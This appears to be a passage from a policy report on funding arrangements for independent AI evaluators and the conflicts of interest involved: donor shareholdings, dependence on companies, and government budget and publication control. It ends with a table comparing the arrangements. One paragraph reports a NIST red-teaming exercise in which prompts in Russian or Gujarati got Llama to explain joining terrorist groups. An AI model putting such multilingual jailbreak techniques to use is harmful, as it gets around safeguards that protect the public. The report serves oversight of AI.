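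Pollution auditors also knew exactly what to measure, whereas in AI, whoever defines the task can make an independent evaluator ineffective by giving it a trivial question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

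### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Charitable money lets evaluators operate without company fees, but some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an investor who backs a new AI company and whose charity funds the company's evaluator. He argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal this, and criticises the standard for letting donors keep their stakes undisclosed. AEF-1's general rule on potential conflicts of interest might apply, but only if the evaluator considers its donor's stake a conflict of its own.

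Real donors have similar ties. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longstanding donor to research on AI risk, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invested in the same round. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of AI safety work. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which El Destape lists among METR's donors. Any of these investors may have sold or given away shares since.

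A donor's stake in a company can easily be worth more than the donor's grants to its evaluator. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $3 million a year and owns $500 million of shares in the company it evaluates. A report that lowers the company's value by 2% costs the donor $10 million. The donor might be annoyed and stop giving, or the evaluator might soften its report for fear of losing the grants. Even a donor with no wish to punish anyone might give less, because the shares were going to pay for the grants.

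Donors who cared only about their shares would have little reason to fund evaluators at all. Many seem to give because they think AI is dangerous, so they probably don't want evaluators to be lenient in general. But they may still want leniency for the company they hold shares in, especially if they invested because they thought it safer than its rivals.

METR's stated safeguards rule out money from AI companies and their employees, but not from an investor in those companies who has never worked at one. Having several large donors reduces the risk that one could pressure METR by threatening to withdraw funding, as long as METR could afford to lose any one of them.

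The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for outside audits, accepts money that METR would refuse. Founded by Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, but employees often own shares in their companies, which gives them a financial interest in those companies' success.

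A charity could keep its donor's investments from influencing its grants by adopting a conflict-of-interest rule from medicine. Bak-Coleman cites the rule that two American heart associations use when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a relevant or competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, a donor with shares in an AI company could stay out of decisions about grants to anyone who evaluates that company or its competitors.

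An evaluator funded by donations still depends on companies for access and computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for.

### Governments that dislike the findings

Politicians can cut the budget of a taxpayer-funded evaluator, although companies and donors cannot. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is particularly exposed, because the executive branch created it and Congress has never formally authorised it. The Trump administration renamed and reorganised it in 2025. Industry sources later told *The New York Times* that CAISI had been "sidelined" (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers for its tests.

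A draft bill from June 2026 would write the center into law and authorise $100 million a year for it in the fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A legal mandate would make the center harder to abolish. But Congress would still have to approve the actual spending in a separate vote, and could provide much less.

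A government can also constrain evaluation by not providing the money in the first place, which has happened in other parts of the US government. The 2018 Evidence Act requires federal agencies to plan evaluations of their own programmes. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that an expert commission had recommended letting agencies reserve a small share of programme budgets for this work, but Congress left that out and told agencies to use their existing procedures. At the Treasury, officials rejected requests to fund a central evaluation team, and the department has fewer than five dedicated full-time evaluators among more than 100,000 staff.

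Public bodies can also withhold results they have already paid for. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. This was part of a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. For example, prompts in Russian or Gujarati could get Meta's Llama model to explain how to join terrorist groups.

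NIST never published the finished report. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials withheld it to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that similar studies had been very difficult to release under President Biden too. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment, so the reported motive rests on insiders' accounts to one magazine. In July 2025 the new administration's AI plan called for this kind of testing.

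If the insiders are right, officials held back the report before the new administration had the power to punish them. An evaluator that softens a report for fear of losing a contract behaves in much the same way. Nobody had to cut NIST's budget, and a guaranteed budget might not have made any difference. A legal duty to publish by a fixed date would have made it harder for officials to avoid a clash with the new administration by withholding the report.

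Moving evaluation outside a government office could give evaluators some distance from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department that would evaluate models, among other tasks. It argues that the centre could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. The centre would be less independent of the government, because its purpose would be to help carry out the administration's AI plan and its funders would not welcome findings that made the plan look bad.

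### Comparing the arrangements

The table includes an arrangement in which a compulsory levy pays for evaluations and the evaluators are chosen by lot. No AI proposal above has both features.

| Arrangement | Who can withdraw the money | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool with free choice | The contributing companies | The evaluated company | The company can still drop a critic |
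| AI Assessment Fund | The contributing companies, most easily by acting together | The nonprofit that runs the fund | Members may leave after a finding that hurts them all |
| Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt out of the fee | The clearinghouse | Political influence on accreditation and assignment |
| Compulsory levy with random assignment | Lawmakers, or officials who approve the budget | Lots drawn among accredited evaluators | Too few qualified evaluators, and lobbying over the rules |
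| Charitable donations | The donors | The donors, through their grants, though companies decide whom to admit | Donors may own shares in the companies |
| Government institute | The legislature and the administration | The government | Officials may bury findings or starve the institute of money |

An evaluator can reduce its risk by combining funding sources that are unlikely to fail together. A report that damages Anthropic might upset a donor who owns Anthropic shares, and a change of government could end a public grant, but neither event would necessarily affect both sources. If each supplied half of a $4 million budget, the evaluator would have $2 million left after losing either one. That is $500,000 less than the yearly costs in the earlier example, so it would need to cut its spending by a fifth or draw the difference from savings each year. It could probably do that for long enough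 to look for a replacement.
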